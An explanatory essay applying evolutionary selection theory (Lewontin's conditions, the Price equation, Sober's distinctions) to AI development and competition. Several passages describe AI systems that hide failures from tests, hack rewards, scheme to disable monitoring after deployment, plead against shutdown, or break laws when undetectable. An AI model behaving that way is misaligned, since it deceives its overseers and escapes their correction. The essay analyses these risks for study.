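# Evolutionary selection pressures on AI systems and whether human institutions can stop them

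## What selection is and when it acts on AI systems

Charles Darwin described evolution by natural selection in 1859. Individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some individuals leave more offspring than others, so the traits of those that reproduce most become more common. Biologists developed the idea for animals and plants, and several philosophers and computer scientists now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems also differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and some spread widely while others find hardly any users. If these conditions are enough for natural selection, the character of future AI systems may depend less on their makers' intentions than on which systems spread, and the ones that spread may harm people. Researchers disagree about whether this follows and whether laws, regulators and other institutions could prevent it.

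In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), the novelist Samuel Butler proposed that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. He predicted that machines would eventually hold supremacy over humanity.

Selection happens when a trait becomes more or less common because the things that have it multiply, or stay in use, at a different rate from those that don't. A trait can be anything that varies, such as a model's size, its licence or how readily it admits a mistake. The selector is whatever determines which variants multiply, and it may be a habitat, a breeder, a customer, a firm or a regulator.

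The breadth of that definition goes back to the geneticist George Price. *The Nature of Selection*, which he wrote around 1971 and which was published after his death (Price 1995), starts from two notions of selection that seem to conflict. In the everyday one, somebody picks good apples out of a box. In Darwin's, nobody picks anything, and the offspring are new individuals rather than a subset of the parents. To cover both, Price compared a set before selection with a set after it, and matched each item in the first with whatever descends from it or corresponds to it in the second. Selection on a property has happened if the amount in the second set that corresponds to each item in the first depends, other than randomly, on how much of the property that item had. Price deliberately left preferences and decisions out of the definition, so it covers frost that kills seedlings, a shopper who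 rejects bruised fruit, and companies that knowingly choose an AI system.

### The three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out the usual test for whether evolution by natural selection will occur. He reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour; the variants survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve while all three hold.

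Lewontin's 1970 version of the third principle is slightly too strong. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives a simple counterexample. Suppose height runs in families and tall individuals have more offspring in this generation, but height makes no difference to anyone's success in the next. The population still becomes taller even though fitness is not heritable, so only the trait has to be heritable. Lewontin's later wording, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, requires only variation, heredity, and different numbers of offspring for different variants. Most people now use this version of the Lewontin conditions.

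The fitness of an AI variant is the rate at which people or programs copy it, imitate it or keep it in use. The term is technical and implies no praise. Fitness depends on how fast a variant reproduces as well as how many offspring it leaves. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that each split into two offspring, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves the same number of offspring, but the first type doubles daily while the second grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day, so the first soon makes up nearly the whole population. Similarly, an AI developer who releases a successor every three months can crowd out one who releases every six, even if each version leads to the same number of new ones.

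The conditions do not require genes. Lewontin pointed out that he had specified no mechanism of inheritance, and that cultural inheritance would do as well as the Mendelian kind. He did not require a struggle over scarce resources either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat are under selection if one divides faster. He also described laboratory work by Spiegelman and colleagues on strands of RNA, which are not alive but multiplied in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. In the plain mixture, an original strand and a mutant both doubled every minute. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders RNA synthesis, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant 2.0. The chemical is an example of a selection pressure, a feature of the surroundings that makes one trait spread faster than another.

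### How AI systems meet them

Variation is the easiest condition to check. Developers offer many models that differ in size, training data, skill, price and behaviour, and customers adapt them further.

Heredity in AI systems takes several routes. The most direct is through a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A developer can copy the weights exactly or fine-tune them, which means training the existing model a little further on new data. A developer can also train a new model from scratch but reuse an older one's code, training data or design. A new model can also learn by imitating an older one's behaviour. Hendrycks (2023) applies Lewontin's conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* and observes that each of these routes carries information from one version to the next without biological reproduction.

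A model trained from scratch can still count as the offspring of its predecessor, even if the two are quite different, because the conditions for selection require little resemblance. Some accounts of evolution require a "replicator", a thing that passes on its structure faithfully. Godfrey-Smith rejects this requirement and asks only that parents and offspring be more alike than two individuals drawn at random from different generations. Price went further and counted Mussorgsky's choice of which pictures at an exhibition to set to music, and at what length, as selection, although the pictures were sketches and the results were bars of piano music.

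The third condition is unequal spread, for which there is census data. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, and traced which ones developers had made from which. One of the smaller family trees starts with Granite 3.1, an IBM language model with 146 descendants. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's original, including five fine-tuned versions and thirteen "quantized" ones, which are compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Only two of those eighteen have descendants of their own.

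The same census found that models from one family resemble each other more than randomly picked pairs do. Models still change quickly between generations. The licence differs between parent and child in about 15% of some 320,000 cases, and the task that the model performs differs in 23%. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent are on average more like each other than either is like the parent, which random copying errors would not produce. Developers tend to alter models in the same direction, such as towards English and shorter documentation. Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions that developers attach to their models, not the weights. Finding out whether a habit such as admitting errors passes from parent to child would require testing the models' behaviour.

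Lewontin's conditions for evolution apply to populations, whatever the source of their variation. On Hugging Face, the variation comes from thousands of people with different purposes. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues instead that AI already has something like natural selection but lacks heritable variation, since many models are single, monolithic things that cannot generate variants of themselves. This is true of a single model, which cannot evolve in Lewontin's sense because it has no population around it. The paper's warning that selection alone makes a population more uniform is a stronger point. If every developer ended up building on the same model, selection would have little variation to act on until somebody made a different one.

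### Chance and design

Unequal family sizes do not by themselves prove selection, because luck produces them too. Suppose two equally good models come out in the same week, and one of them gains most of the users because the other's servers happened to be down that day. Every trait of the lucky model is now more common, including traits that no user noticed or cared about. Biologists call this kind of change drift. Price compared it to eggs that a grocer labels "selected" and has in fact picked at random; any buyer who found out would say that nobody had selected them. (What Laufer and colleagues call "drift" is nearly the opposite: a steady tendency for one licence or language to replace another.)

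According to Godfrey-Smith, a trait evolves by natural selection rather than drift only if differences in that trait help cause the differences in reproduction. Statistics alone cannot establish this, because an accident can produce the same numbers that selection would.

His criterion also identifies a third possibility, in which a trait spreads because it occurs alongside another trait that is being selected. Price gives the example of a prospector who chooses rocks by their gleam of gold and also comes home with plenty of silver, because silver occurs in the same mineral. Similarly, an AI model with an unnoticed tendency to flatter its users could spread only because it is cheap. Flattery would become more common, but the selection would be on cost, so a campaign to make users dislike flattery would target the wrong trait.

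Deliberate design also differs from selection. If an engineer sends every running copy of a model an update that makes it more cautious, caution becomes more common through design alone, because no copy has multiplied faster than any other. Caution can also spread by selection, without any new design, if nobody alters the models and customers gradually leave the bold ones for the cautious ones. Real AI development constantly mixes the two. Engineers produce candidates with a purpose in mind, and then tests, managers and buyers determine which candidates survive.

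Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, separates design from fitness in a model of AI programs that write their own successors. Design is the probability that a given parent program will propose a given successor, and fitness is the computing power that people allot to each program's descendants. People control only fitness in this model. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how fast populations adapt to a changed environment through three processes. In the Darwinian case, individuals cannot alter the behaviour they inherit, so the population adapts only as well-suited individuals multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at the start. In the Lamarckian case, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In the agent-directed case, they also generate several variants of themselves, test them and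 keep the best. When learning is effective enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest.

Natural selection still acts on AI development, even though AI development looks much more like the two faster processes, because Lo and Zhao include selection among lineages in all three cases. Godfrey-Smith argues that selection can act on variants that somebody designed for a goal, contrary to some summaries of Darwinism in which variation must be random. He concedes that selection then explains less of the result. If engineers design only cautious models, competition among those models explains little of the survivors' caution.

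### The Price equation

The causal question needs evidence about particular cases. How far a trait moves, given the rates of spread, is a matter of arithmetic, which Price (1970) reduced to one line in a short note in *Nature*. In modern notation it reads:

$$\Delta \bar z \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} \;+\; \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Take a population of running AI systems and number them. The symbols then mean the following.

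- $z$ is the trait, and each system $i$ has a value $z_i$. For a trait that a system either has or lacks, the value is 1 or 0.
- $\bar z$ is the average of the trait over the population, and $\Delta \bar z$ is the change in that average from one round to the next.
- $w$ is fitness. The value $w_i$ is the number of systems in the next round that descend from system $i$, counting the system itself if it stays in use. $\bar w$ is the average fitness.
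- $\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$ is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of the products $w_i z_i$, minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to spread faster, and negative if they tend to spread more slowly.
- $\Delta z$ is the change in transmission. For system $i$ it is the average trait value among its descendants minus its own value, and $\operatorname{E}$ stands for the average over the population.

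The first term, the selection term, is the part of the change that arises because some systems spread faster than others. The second, the transmission term, is the part that arises because descendants differ from their ancestors, as when an engineer retrains a model between versions. The equation follows algebraically from the definitions and requires no assumptions about genes. Price suggested applying it to a university course, which involves no reproduction. With pass rates in place of fitness and students' IQ as the trait, the equation gives the difference in average IQ between those who enter the course and those who complete it.

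A simple example illustrates the selection term. Suppose a hundred companies each run one AI system. Fifty run model A, which reports its failures (trait value 0), and fifty run model B, which hides them (trait value 1). B looks more reliable and so gains customers. Every ten copies of B become twelve in the next round, while the number of copies of A stays the same. Neither model changes, so the transmission term is zero.

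| Model | Trait $z$ | Copies now | Growth factor $w$ | Copies next round | Share next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reports failures | 0 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 | 45.5% |
| B, hides failures | 1 | 50 | 1.2 | 60 | 54.5% |

Average fitness is $(1.0 + 1.2)/2 = 1.1$, and the average trait value is 0.5. The product $wz$ is 0 for every copy of A and 1.2 for every copy of B, so its average is 0.6. The covariance is $0.6 - 1.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. Dividing by the average fitness gives the rise in the average trait value, $0.05/1.1 \approx 0.045$. B's share therefore goes from 50% to 54.5%, which matches a direct count of 60 copies out of 110.

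No one has removed any copies of A, and A's owners may notice nothing. If the growth factors stay the same for ten rounds, there will still be fifty copies of A but about 310 of B, so 86% of all systems will hide their failures.

The effect of selection also depends on the starting mix. If only one of the hundred copies is B, the same advantage raises B's share in the first round from 1% to about 1.2%, because a rare trait can have only a small covariance with anything else. If there are no copies of B, the covariance is zero, however well B would have done.

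In the toy case, average fitness also rises, from 1.1 to about 1.109, in the same step that makes the population less candid. The rise in fitness is an instance of Fisher's fundamental theorem, which Harris derives by treating fitness itself as the trait. If successors are exact copies, average fitness grows by the variance in fitness divided by its mean, here $0.01/1.1$. Harris shows that average fitness is no longer guaranteed to rise once programs design successors unlike themselves.

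### What the conditions leave open

The claim that the three conditions together suffice for evolution needs some care. Godfrey-Smith collects cases where all three hold but the average does not change, for example because the offspring of the fittest fall slightly short of their parents, which cancels the gain. The selection term can also be zero when fitness differs widely. If customers abandon both the assistants that refuse too many requests and those that refuse too few, the extremes disappear but the average refusal rate may not change. These cases are exceptions, and AI developers have no particular reason to count on them.

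A more serious limit is that the conditions require little. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development can satisfy them but call them minimal. Populations that satisfy them differ in how faithfully they copy, whether they change in small or large steps, and whether features pass only from parent to offspring or also between unrelated lineages. AI developers borrow freely from competitors and sometimes replace a whole design at once. Both practices weaken selection among lineages because they make the spread of a trait depend less on the success of the lineage that carries it. The strength of selection on AI systems therefore has to be measured. Model B's 20% advantage in the example above was an assumption. With a 1% advantage, under the same formula, B would need about 180 rounds to reach the share it reached in ten.

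The surroundings, rather than the conditions for selection, determine which traits spread. The RNA strands, for example, grew equally fast until a chemical in the mixture made their growth rates differ. Harris leaves the source of fitness open for the same reason. People might allocate computing power by scores on a well-defined task or by how much a system impresses them in conversation, and the two rules could favour very different systems.

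Neither $w$ nor $z$ measures anyone's welfare, so whether the outcome is bad is a separate question. Model B spread because its buyers could not see the failures it hid. If those buyers could reliably detect hidden failures, and the two growth factors swapped as a result, the covariance would be −0.05, and 54.5% of the systems would report their failures after one round.

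## What a selection effect explains and what it leaves unexplained

Model B, which hides its failures, spread because customers thought it was more reliable. If they had bought it only because it was cheap, the Price equation could have given the same result. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished these two kinds of case in *The Nature of Selection* (1984).

### Selection for and selection of

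Sober's example is a toy that sorts balls by size. *From Toys to Games* describes it as a stack of platforms whose holes get narrower from top to bottom. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because a small red ball would also have fallen through and a large green one would have stayed near the top.

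In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than those with the alternatives. There is selection of a trait if the organisms that have it are fitter on average, for whatever reason. A trait can therefore help its bearers and still decline. Suppose that candour wins customers for an AI model, but all the candid models are slow, and slowness loses more customers than candour wins. There is then selection for candour, even though candid models become rarer.

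Suppose a developer tests several models on users and keeps the one with the highest approval ratings, which turns out to flatter people. If users rated it highly because it flattered them, there was selection for flattery, even if the developer wanted only helpfulness and the users would have said the same. If users instead liked its clear explanations, and the model learned both habits from the same training data, there was only selection of flattery. Researchers have measured flattery in chatbots, but a high score is compatible with either case. An experiment could distinguish them by changing only how much the model flatters and checking whether the ratings change.

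The developer's intentions do not settle which trait is selected for. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that a claim about selection for a trait could be true only if some mind did the choosing, or if there were laws about which traits make organisms fitter. Nature has no such mind, and Fodor saw no such laws, since the world is full of both large and small creatures. Sober replies that the toy has no mind either, yet even Fodor agrees that its mechanism makes it sort by shape or size and not by colour. He adds that Fodor's argument about laws leaves out the environment. No law makes large animals fitter than small ones in general, but biologists have models of which trait will do better under given conditions. According to a model by the statistician Ronald Fisher, there will be selection for producing equal numbers of sons and daughters in a randomly mating population where both take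 the same resources to raise.

By the same reasoning, a general law that flattering AI spreads is unlikely. A more plausible generalisation would be that it spreads under particular conditions, such as when users rate answers immediately and cannot check them.

Knowing that flattering models have been spreading faster can be enough to forecast that they will keep doing so, as long as nothing else changes. Choosing a remedy also requires knowing why they spread. If users rate these models highly for their clear explanations, the developer can train the flattery away and keep the ratings. But if users like the flattery itself, a less flattering model will score worse, and the same selection process will tend to bring flattery back.

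### The classroom and the entry test

Even a correct account of what there was selection for may not explain why a particular individual has a trait. In the 1984 book, Sober imagines a room that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The entry test explains why everybody in the room can read, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. Sam could read before taking the test, thanks to teachers, parents and practice, and would have been able to read even if there had been no test. Sober concluded that natural selection likewise explains why a population consists of individuals with a trait, but not why any one of those individuals has it.

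The philosopher Karen Neander objected in 1988, and again in 1995, that the entry test is a poor model of evolution because it happens only once, whereas natural selection is cumulative. Suppose a complex trait requires two mutations, the second is useful only with the first, and one offspring in a thousand acquires the second. If ten organisms carry the first mutation and each leaves one offspring, the combination will arise about once in a hundred generations. If selection has already spread the first mutation to a thousand organisms, the combination will arise about once in every generation. Selection has not caused either mutation, but it has made the combination a hundred times more likely to appear. Neander argued that selection therefore helps explain how individuals come to have such traits, as well as how the traits spread.

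Sober's 1995 reply depends on which individuals would have existed under different selection. *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection* (Helgeson, 2015) reconstructs it with four organisms that reproduce asexually. Selection favours trait b, so organism 1 survives and produces organism 3, which also has b. If selection had favoured the alternative trait B, organism 2 would have survived instead and produced organism 4, with B. Different selection would not have given organism 3 the other trait, because organism 3 would never have existed. On this account, selection explains why the world contains organism 3 rather than organism 4, but not why organism 3 has b rather than B.

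This reply does not affect Neander's arithmetic. Selection can make a complex trait far more likely to arise somewhere in a population, whether or not it explains why a particular organism has the trait rather than lacking it. The remaining disagreement is about what would count as the same organism in a different history. Helgeson argues that both sides need an answer and that Neander's side has not supplied one. In everyday cases, people use continuity to decide. A commuter who took the train and arrived at nine would have been the same commuter if he had walked and arrived later, because the two histories share everything up to the choice. Organisms born generations after two histories diverge have no such shared past. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, defends Sober's side, while Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, argues that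 Sober's side depends on a faulty test of what is relevant to an explanation.

### Training and the market

The question of identity is often easier for AI, because a developer can save a copy of a model partway through training. Suppose the developer trains one copy further with raters who reward flattery and another with raters who penalise it. Both resulting models are continuous with the saved one and differ because of the ratings, so the ratings explain why the first model flatters rather than not flattering. Sober's argument doesn't apply, since no other individual has taken the model's place. Training keeps what scores well, as the entry test does, but it is more like Sam's reading lessons.

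A market that chooses among finished models is much closer to the entry test. If customers abandon blunt assistants for flattering ones, their choices explain why most assistants in use are flattering, but not why any particular assistant flatters. It already did so before anyone bought it, because of how its developer trained it.

Neander's point applies again over several releases. Developers build on the models that sold well, so a flattering bestseller may become the starting point for twenty new models while its blunt competitor becomes the starting point for one. Any new habit that depends on flattery, such as skilful manipulation of a user's pride, then has twenty chances to appear instead of one. Customers' earlier choices would have made manipulation more likely even if they never wanted it.

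### Several motives behind one behaviour

Training explains a model's behavior more directly than the market can, but it may not settle what the model's motives are. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) applies the idea of selection to "cognitive patterns", computations inside a single AI that influence what it does. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the AI's actions and adjusts the AI's weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The patterns that led to those actions gain influence within the network but leave no offspring, so this is a looser sense of selection than Lewontin's.

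Mallen and Shlegeris's main example is an AI that writes code. Its reward in training is the number of automatic tests its code passes plus a score from a second model that judges the work. Some of the tests are wrong, and the AI must pass those too to earn the highest reward. They describe three kinds of motive that could each produce this behaviour.

- A fitness-seeker aims at being selected, or at something that closely causes it, such as reward.
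- A schemer has some long-term goal of its own and performs well in training because it will have more power to pursue that goal once the developer puts it to use.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower drives, for example to pass tests and to please whoever is judging, with no single aim behind them.

If all three earn exactly the same reward, reward does not covary with the difference between them, so the selection term is zero. Selection then explains the AI's behaviour but not its motive, which depends on other influences that the model groups together as "implicit priors". One is what the AI learned from human text before reinforcement learning began. Another is simplicity, which may favour one general aim over many special ones. Speed may favour the kludge, because habits require less reasoning. Schemers might be likely because many different long-term goals would lead to scheming.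 These considerations point in different directions, and nobody has a reliable way to weigh them against each other.

The motives matter because they can lead to different behaviour outside training. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), gives the example of an AI that seeks long-term power, which would behave well in training but might disable human monitoring once in use. A kludge that cheats on coding tests is less likely to do something so different from its behaviour in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the reasons for expecting AIs to seek reward apply equally to related aims, so cheating that raises an AI's score does not show that the AI is seeking the score.

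Developers can sometimes tell the motives apart by changing the conditions. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An AI that wants reward accepts, even if it knows that developers will then retrain it. An AI that wants to keep its influence after training refuses, but so would a well-behaved one. The test can therefore expose reward-seeking, but it can't show that an AI that refuses has good motives.

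The behavioural selection model is an argument about incentives, with few measurements behind it. It does not predict that AIs will end up with the motives that earn the most reward, because training is never that thorough. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded. Early accidents can also have lasting effects. An AI penalised early on for a crude cheat may never try a subtler one that would have succeeded. This is the reverse of Neander's cumulative effect. The follow-up post acknowledges a larger omission, an AI's own reflection, which might be the main source of its motives. It also predicts that AIs' motives will keep changing during use, through shared memory and communication, much as culture changes people's.

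### What is being selected

So far the individuals under selection have been models, or patterns inside them. The unit might instead be a set of weights, or a model line (the successive versions that a developer sells under one name). It might be a prompt or persona (the instructions or character that make the same weights behave differently for different users). It might also be a firm, since its models can go out of use when it goes bankrupt, or a person together with the AI they rely on.

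Whether a case counts as selection can depend on the unit chosen. Suppose a hundred accountants each use an assistant, and all the assistants run on identical weights. Fifty assistants have prompts that make them flattering, and the other fifty have prompts that make them blunt. Over a year, ten accountants switch from blunt to flattering assistants, leaving sixty flattering and forty blunt.

- By weights, there has been no selection, because all the weights are the same.
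- By prompts, there has been strong selection. The flattering prompt has a growth factor of 1.2 and the blunt one 0.8.
- By pairs of accountant and assistant, there has again been no selection. All hundred pairs are still there, and ten of them have changed. The rise of ten percentage points belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation instead of the selection term.

Then suppose that all hundred accountants retire, and that each trainee copies the assistant of the accountant who taught them. Flattered accountants made more mistakes and attracted fewer trainees, an average of 0.8 each against 1.3 for the others. The sixty flattering pairs therefore leave 48 successors, and the forty blunt pairs leave 52. Selection among pairs has reduced flattery by more than the year's switching increased it. If the averages had been 0.9 and 1.15, the flattering pairs would have left 54 successors,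 and flattery would still have gained overall. Someone who counted only prompts during the year would have predicted a steady rise in both cases.

The biologist Paul Rainey produced a reversal of this kind in bacteria, which he describes in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). The experiment used two strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Sixty small wells each began with a community of both strains in equal parts, which looks yellow. Every 48 hours the experimenters discarded thirty communities and used each of the other thirty to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green cells, which grow slightly faster, took over every community within 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, both strains persisted, because selection among communities overcame selection among cells.

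Rainey argues that people and AI could come to form communities of this kind. This would happen if society required people to carry AI devices and each child's device received a copy of the algorithms on the parents' devices. Human-AI pairs would then satisfy Lewontin's conditions as units in their own right. Rainey expects selection among pairs to make the partners more dependent on each other and to align their interests, but worries that someone could manipulate the arrangement to do harm.

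Such selection can work if it is strong enough, as it did in the bacteria, but the experimenters discarded half the communities every two days. Human generations last decades, while developers replace AI models every few months or years. Unless parents' devices somehow preserved the same AI characteristics through dozens of replacements, selection among families would have little time to counteract selection among models. Selection among pairs would act faster if trainees copied their teachers' assistants or teams copied other teams.

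Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) compares inheritance through families with two other possibilities. In the first, AI systems might reproduce as lineages of their own and form partnerships with people, much as once-independent microbes merged into complex cells. Such partners can have conflicting interests, and the partnership may need policing or sanctions to survive. In the second, AI systems might persist without reproducing and affect human evolution by changing the conditions in which people live. Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit the second description, since developers retrain and update them and they persist "without independent reproduction".

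That seems to conflict with Hendrycks, who treats new versions of a model as descendants of old ones, but the two are mostly counting different things. If a developer replaces a model everywhere with its update, we naturally speak of one system that has changed. If the developer releases five variants and users abandon four, counting five offspring is more useful, because the success of one over the others is part of the explanation.

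### Evidence from the models that passed

Selection also affects what people can learn from studying AI. A selection effect is a pattern in a population caused by which members remained in it. Developers test their models and don't release some of those that fail, so outsiders can examine only a filtered sample of the models that were trained.

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 60 are sound and 40 have a serious fault. Of the faulty models, 30 show the fault openly and the other 10 behave well whenever they recognise a test. The developer's tests catch 27 of the 30 but only one of the 10, and every sound model passes.

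| Candidate models | Before testing | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 60 |
| Faulty, fault shows in tests | 30 | 3 |
| Faulty, fault hidden in tests | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 72 |

Testing has cut the share of faulty models from 40% to about 17%. But an outsider who studied only the released models would greatly underestimate how often training produces the fault. Only a quarter of the faulty candidates hid the fault, but three quarters of the faulty released models do, because the tests removed most of the faulty candidates that didn't. The outsider might therefore wrongly conclude that training usually teaches models to hide their faults.

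Mallen and Shlegeris expect a version of this effect in practice. Developers test AIs to remove badly motivated ones, and an AI that openly chases reward may well fail. A competent schemer is less likely to fail, because it wants the developer to release it. If developers keep adjusting the training until a model passes, they may also teach it to recognise tests and behave well in them. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Both filtering and retraining can leave a developer with models that look better in tests than they are in use.

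Public collections have a similar limitation. The family trees that Laufer and colleagues traced on Hugging Face include only models that someone chose to upload, so a model that appears to have no descendants may have had several that their makers deleted or kept private. Researchers would need developers' records of rejected candidates to find out how often training produces a fault. Every released model has already passed its developer's tests, so to find out how many faulty models got through, researchers would also need evidence that wasn't used to decide on their release, such as how the models behave in ordinary use.

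## The argument that competition favours selfish AI

Selection can make AI systems more candid or less so, depending on what spreads. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, expects competition to push them in a harmful direction, and he bases this on three premises.

1. AI agents will vary, their successors will retain many of their features, and some will spread faster than others.
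2. Competition among firms and among militaries will weaken safety measures, so the agents that spread will be the most competitive ones rather than the ones people would ideally choose.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. If they are also more intelligent than people, humanity could end up like gorillas, which face extinction because their needs conflict with human goals, even though few people want to harm them.

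### What counts as selfish

In lecture slides on the paper, Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, even though the lion knows nothing about genetics. The definition applies to the information rather than the individual, so it also covers a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder, since she protects relatives that carry the same genes. For the same reason, Hendrycks usually calls AIs selfish if they help each other but not people.

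Under this broad definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it has no idea what a human is. So has an AI that pleads not to be switched off, if the plea keeps it running. Word processors that replaced typists would also count as selfish. This breadth makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. Hendrycks sometimes goes further and writes that selfish agents will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", but selfish behaviour in the defined sense is not enough to establish that claim about motives.

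### How many lineages there are

Hendrycks thinks it improbable that one trustworthy laboratory will invent human-level AI, sell it cheaply and so shape nearly every AI in the world. He argues that armies, companies and private users want different things, that groups of specialised agents outperform groups of identical ones, and that a varied population is less likely to fail all at once.

Many AI models already exist, but only a handful of developers build the most capable ones, and in a small population luck can outweigh selection. As a rough test of which matters more, population geneticists multiply the population size, $N$, by the trait's selective advantage, $s$. Selection mostly determines whether the trait spreads if the result is far above 1, and chance does if it is far below 1. With five model lines and a 5% advantage, the result is 0.25.

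The geneticist Motoo Kimura's approximation gives the probability $u$ that a trait eventually takes over a population of constant size, if a share $p$ of the population has it at the start:

$$u = \frac{1-e^{-2Nsp}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

| | Five frontier lines | 2,000 derivative models |
|---|---|---|
| Size times a 5% advantage | 0.25 | 100 |
| Models with the trait at the start | 1 (20%) | 20 (1%) |
| Probability of takeover with no advantage | 20% | 1% |
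| Probability of takeover with a 5% advantage | 24% | 86% |

The advantage hardly matters among the five frontier lines, but it makes an unlikely outcome probable among derivative models, which other people make by adapting a released model. Public repositories hold far more than 2,000 derivative models.

However, selection can only act on features in which derivatives differ. If every version of a popular model inherits a tendency to deceive, the relevant population is again the few original models. But counting five companies may understate the number of variants, because frontier developers try many candidates before each release and copy each other's methods. Some advantages are also much larger than 5%. A trait that doubled a line's growth would bring the product of population size and advantage to 5 even with five lines. A small population can still be dangerous, since a harmful trait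 that starts in one line of five has a 20% chance of taking over by luck alone.

### Competition and safety measures

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety, since developers lost some control at each step as performance improved. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasons for a move were much harder to work out. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned or foreseen. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

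This trend is real, but it does not show that firms drop safety measures they could have kept, because nobody knew how to build something like ChatGPT out of explicit rules. In Sober's terms, there was selection for performance and only selection of opacity, which came along with it. Competition also does not erode safety everywhere. Hendrycks himself cites American commercial aviation, a competitive but closely regulated industry in which deaths fell by 95% in twenty years. His examples from AI stop in 2023, and the premise needs evidence about what AI firms do when a safety measure loses them customers.

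His military example is more persuasive. In it, commanders believe they will certainly lose a war unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, and that doing so carries a 10% risk of losing control of them. If they see the war as a fight for survival, they may accept the risk. If both sides accept it and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 19%.

But the danger in this example does not depend on evolution, because a single generation of commanders and weapons is enough to produce it. Selection operates over repeated rounds, when others imitate the armies or firms that took the risk and came to no harm.

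### The agent told not to get caught

Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with constraints such as "don't break the law". Less responsible companies weaken this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Their agents can do everything the law-abiding agents can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. The two kinds of agent may behave identically for months, until a profitable and undetectable crime becomes possible. The agent with the weaker constraint then commits it, and its owner gains an advantage that others want to copy.

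Having more options cannot hurt an agent that always chooses well, but it can hurt one that misjudges the risk. Suppose a fraud earns \$100, which the owner keeps, and the fine is \$500. If the chance of detection is 10%, the fraud gains \$50 on average. If it is 25%, the fraud loses \$25. An agent that thinks the chance is 10% when it is really 25% will keep committing frauds that cost its owner money, and the law-abiding agent will do better. The weaker constraint can also be a disadvantage before the agent has broken any law, if customers find out about it and stop trusting the agent.

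In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that everyone wants ruthless assistants, since not everyone tries to hire ruthless employees. He also suggested that people could discipline AIs with contracts like those economists study between employers and workers, and stop investing in AIs that shirk. Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen asked why anyone that worried had not built a formal model that included both customer choice and this kind of discipline.

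Hendrycks's paper contains part of an answer. People choose the AIs that seem useful to them, and an AI can seem more useful than it is. Harris has since made this precise in his model of AIs that design their successors. If deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness, selection favours both deception and real ability. For example, if fitness is the sum of the two, an AI with 8 points of ability and 3 of deception spreads faster than an honest one with 10 points of ability. Harris suggests that people could reduce the problem by allotting computing power according to an objective test instead of their own impressions.

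Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, examine whether agents that ignore rules outcompete those that follow them. In their model, each copy of an agent either pursues its task or follows a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions, and only the copies that took it reproduce. If the environment always rewards the task, agents that ignore the rule grow fastest. But if each generation has a one-in-five chance of rewarding the rule instead, a lineage that always pursues the task dies out the first time this happens. Its chance of surviving ten generations is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule.

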